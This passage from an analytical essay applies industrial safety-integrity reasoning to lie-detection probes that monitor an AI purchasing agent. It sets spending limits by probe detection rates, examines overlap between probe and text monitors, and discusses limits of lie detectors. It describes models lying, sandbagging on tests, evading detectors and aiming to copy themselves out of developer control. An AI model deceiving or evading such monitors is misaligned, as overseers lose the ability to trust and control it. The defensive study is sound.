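Incomplete tests are a problem for both shutdown systems and probes. In an example from the 61508 Association, a shutdown system reduces risk 717-fold if yearly tests reveal every hidden fault, but only 295-fold after allowing for faults that the tests miss. The valve test, for instance, doesn't check for internal leaks, which account for 15% of valve failures. Similarly, if researchers test a probe only on lies they told a model to tell, they don't learn how well it detects spontaneous lies.

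Safety functions below SIL 1 can still be useful. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) calls functions that reduce risk by a factor of ten or less "sub-SIL". HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* requires operators of these functions to have competent staff, a precise specification, regular tests for hidden faults and control over changes, including access to the software. These measures would all suit a probe. HSE also wants the safety function to be independent of the control system where reasonably practicable. A probe cannot fully meet this requirement because its input comes from the model it monitors.

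### A certificate with three levels

The purchasing company wants to prevent losses from orders based on information the model internally represents as false. At level 1, its certificate lets the agent spend up to €1,800 per task without a person's approval. At level 2 the limit is €500, and at level 3 the agent may only draft orders.

Some of the conditions are exact:

- **H:** A signed attestation confirms that the provider is running the model, system prompt, probe and threshold whose hashes are in the certificate.
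- **N:** The agent's network connection reaches only the model, approved suppliers and the payment service.
- **B₁₈₀₀ and B₅₀₀:** The payment service rejects any payment that would take the task's total above €1,800 or €500.

The others concern the probe:

- **V:** The calibration record is current and covers this configuration and length of task.
- **P:** The probe has read every answer that the order depends on, and no score exceeds the threshold.
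- **A:** At least one score exceeds the threshold.

The three guarantees are then

g₁ = H ∧ N ∧ B₁₈₀₀ ∧ V ∧ P

g₂ = H ∧ N ∧ B₅₀₀ ∧ ¬A

g₃ = true

In Schneider and colleagues' ConSerts, each piece of runtime evidence must be true or false, but a probe has three possible outcomes: an alarm, a valid reading without an alarm, or no valid reading. The certificate therefore needs two true-or-false variables, P and A. Both are false if the probe is missing or abstains.

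The provider supplies P and A, and its own certificate would guarantee that a named probe was run on a particular answer and that the score did not exceed the threshold. The company's certificate requires this guarantee, but neither certificate states that the model is honest.

The spending limits are based on how much the risk of deception falls when the probe doesn't flag an answer. Suppose the company accepts a €500 limit without a probe, one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, and a deceptive answer costs the whole amount. The expected loss is then 50 cents per task. If a probe that detects 73.2% of deceptive answers doesn't flag an answer, the risk that it is deceptive is about 1 in 3,700, so a limit of €1,850 gives the same expected loss. The certificate rounds this down to €1,800.

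With 96% detection, the limit could be about €12,400. If the probe caught only 9% of lies, as one did with spontaneous lies from Llama 8B, the limit would be only about €545 at a 1% false-alarm rate, and level 1 would hardly be worth having. The calculation also assumes that the model is no more likely to lie on large orders and that the company can afford to lose the full amount on a single task.

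The table shows what the system does in each case.

| Event | Highest level available | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Valid reading, no alarm | 1 | The agent may spend up to €1,800 |
| Alarm | 3 | Hold the order, fetch the offers directly from the suppliers, and have a person decide |
| No verdict before the deadline | 2 | The agent may spend up to €500, and the software records the failure |
| Probe abstains because it has no certified threshold | 2 | The agent may spend up to €500 while the developers collect more calibration tasks |
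| Task longer than the calibration covers, no alarm | 2 | The agent may spend up to €500 |
| Hash does not match | 3 | A person handles all orders until someone has retested the new version |
| Network rule or both spending limits not in force | 3 | The agent stops buying until the company restores them |

An alarm leads to a lower level than a missing verdict because it is evidence of deception. It raises the risk from 0.1% to about 6.8%, so even a €500 order has an expected loss of €34. About 14 in 15 held orders would still be honest, so the company should review them rather than accuse the provider. A missing verdict is not normally evidence of deception, and the company had already accepted the €500 limit without a probe.

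This arrangement gives a dishonest provider a reason to withhold verdicts, since a missing verdict has milder consequences for it than an alarm. The company should therefore count missing verdicts and treat an unusually high number of them as an alarm.

A monitor like SafeML could help determine V. If it detected a large difference between the current task and the calibration tasks, the software could set V to false, and the agent would drop to level 2. The monitor would also need testing, because an agent can lie in a new way on a task that resembles the calibration tasks.

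### Adding a text monitor

The company could also have a text monitor read the transcript and grant level 1 only if neither monitor raises an alarm. How much this helps depends on whether the two monitors miss the same lies. Suppose the probe misses 26.8% of lies, the text monitor misses 20%, and together they raise false alarms on 2% of honest tasks.

| Share of the probe's misses that the text monitor also misses | Lies missed by both | Silence from both divides the odds by |
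|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent misses) | 5.4% | 18 |
| 50% | 13.4% | 7.3 |
| 75% (greatest possible overlap) | 20% | 4.9 |

The text monitor alone would divide the odds by 5 at a 1% false-alarm rate. So if the probe and the monitor overlap as much as possible, the probe adds false alarms but no protection.

Industrial engineers allow for this effect with a "beta factor", the share of failures that affect all the redundant parts at once. In the 61508 Association's example of two valves that back each other up, the beta factor is 10%, but shared faults account for about nine-tenths of the probability that both valves fail. Two monitors could share a fault if they were trained on the same examples, or if a lie differs only slightly from the truth.

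Gao's results allow a rough test of how much a probe and a text classifier overlap. The last column of the table, calculated from his figures, gives the detection rate to expect if the probe and the classifier missed cases independently and either could raise the alarm.

| Dataset, at the 5% false-alarm setting | Text alone | Probe alone | Combined | If misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
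| Models Under Pressure | 38% | 50% | 64% | 69% |
| LASR | 61% | 72% | 72% | 89% |
| AgentDojo | 5% | 5% | 3% | 10% |

On Models Under Pressure, the combination came close to the independent case. On LASR, adding text to the probe did not improve detection. At the 10% setting on AgentDojo, the text classifier and the combined monitor made the same decision on all 38 bad cases, so the activations contributed nothing. The comparison slightly favours the last column, because Gao's combined monitor had to stay within a single 5% budget, while two separate alarms could use up to twice that.

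Because of these differences, an integrator cannot use the two monitors' separate error rates to calculate how much combining them helps. The integrator has to run both on the same known lies and count how many both miss. Anthropic's encouraging result for such a pairing was for harmful content, not lies.

A chain-of-thought monitor may be the more useful check to pair with a probe if the provider reveals the model's reasoning. On the models that Cooney and colleagues trained to lie, such a monitor had a median balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of honest cases it passes) of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. Their "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.65, and the earlier deception probe 0.52. But the researchers had kept only cases where the written reasoning showed the hidden belief, which favoured the monitor.

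### The weak hope and the strong hope

Cooney and colleagues describe two hopes for lie detectors. Under the *weak hope*, a detector is one of several auditing tools and only has to provide some useful signal, even if it reacts to something that accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour. Under the *strong hope*, a detector supports high-confidence claims about what a model believes, for example that there is at least a 95% probability that the model does not believe it has a certain goal.

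The purchasing certificate needs only the weak hope, since the payment service limits the loss whatever the model believes. But a weak detector still allows very little extra spending. If the "Did you lie?" probe had a 1% false-alarm rate, a balanced accuracy of 0.65 would mean it detected 31% of lies. The probe's silence would then reduce the odds of a lie by a factor of only 1.4, which would justify a limit of about €700.

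One argument for concentrating on the weak hope is that safety depends on preventing harmful behaviour, whatever the model believes. A model might also pursue a bad goal without being aware of it, so even an honest answer would not reveal the goal. The argument for the strong hope is that the most dangerous models may need to know their goal in many contexts to follow a consistent plan without getting caught. Evidence that a model believes it has a bad goal could be more informative than one harmful action, which might be a mistake the model is unlikely to repeat.

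In an appendix, Cooney and colleagues sketch the argument that the strong hope would require. Its top-level claim might be that there is less than a 5% probability that a model believes it has the goal of copying itself out of its developer's control. The argument breaks this claim down into measurable quantities, such as the detector's miss rate, and assumptions that those measurements still apply in real use.

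The claim also depends on how likely the belief seemed before the test. At a 1% false-alarm rate, someone who started at 50% would need a detector with a miss rate of at most 5.2% to get below 5% when the detector raises no alarm, while someone who started at 10% could accept a miss rate of 47%. This starting probability has to come from evidence other than the detector.

One of the sketch's three main gaps is in measuring the miss rate. Testers must build models that lie, then prove that those models believe the opposite of what they say. Proving this is a form of lie detection, so the test contains only lies that some method can already detect, and the lies that matter most may be harder to detect.

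A capable model might also recognise the test and make its lies easier to detect there than in real use. Cooney and colleagues think this problem may be easier to address than other forms of sandbagging, because testers can verify whether a model has evaded a detector and can therefore train it to evade one. They know of no work that studies the problem directly for lie detectors.

Testers have far less computing power and data than the companies that train the most capable models. Ordinary training might therefore put more pressure on a model to evade detection than testers can reproduce, in which case the measured miss rate would be too low. Letting testers train models directly against the detector might make up for some of this difference, but it is unclear how much.

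Cooney and colleagues do not expect that anyone can currently make this argument with high confidence. Even on prompted lies, which are easier to detect, their best detector that used a single layer and no written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of only 0.91 on the large model GLM 5.1. They leave open whether a fully satisfactory argument is possible, even after several rounds of contests with models built to evade detection.
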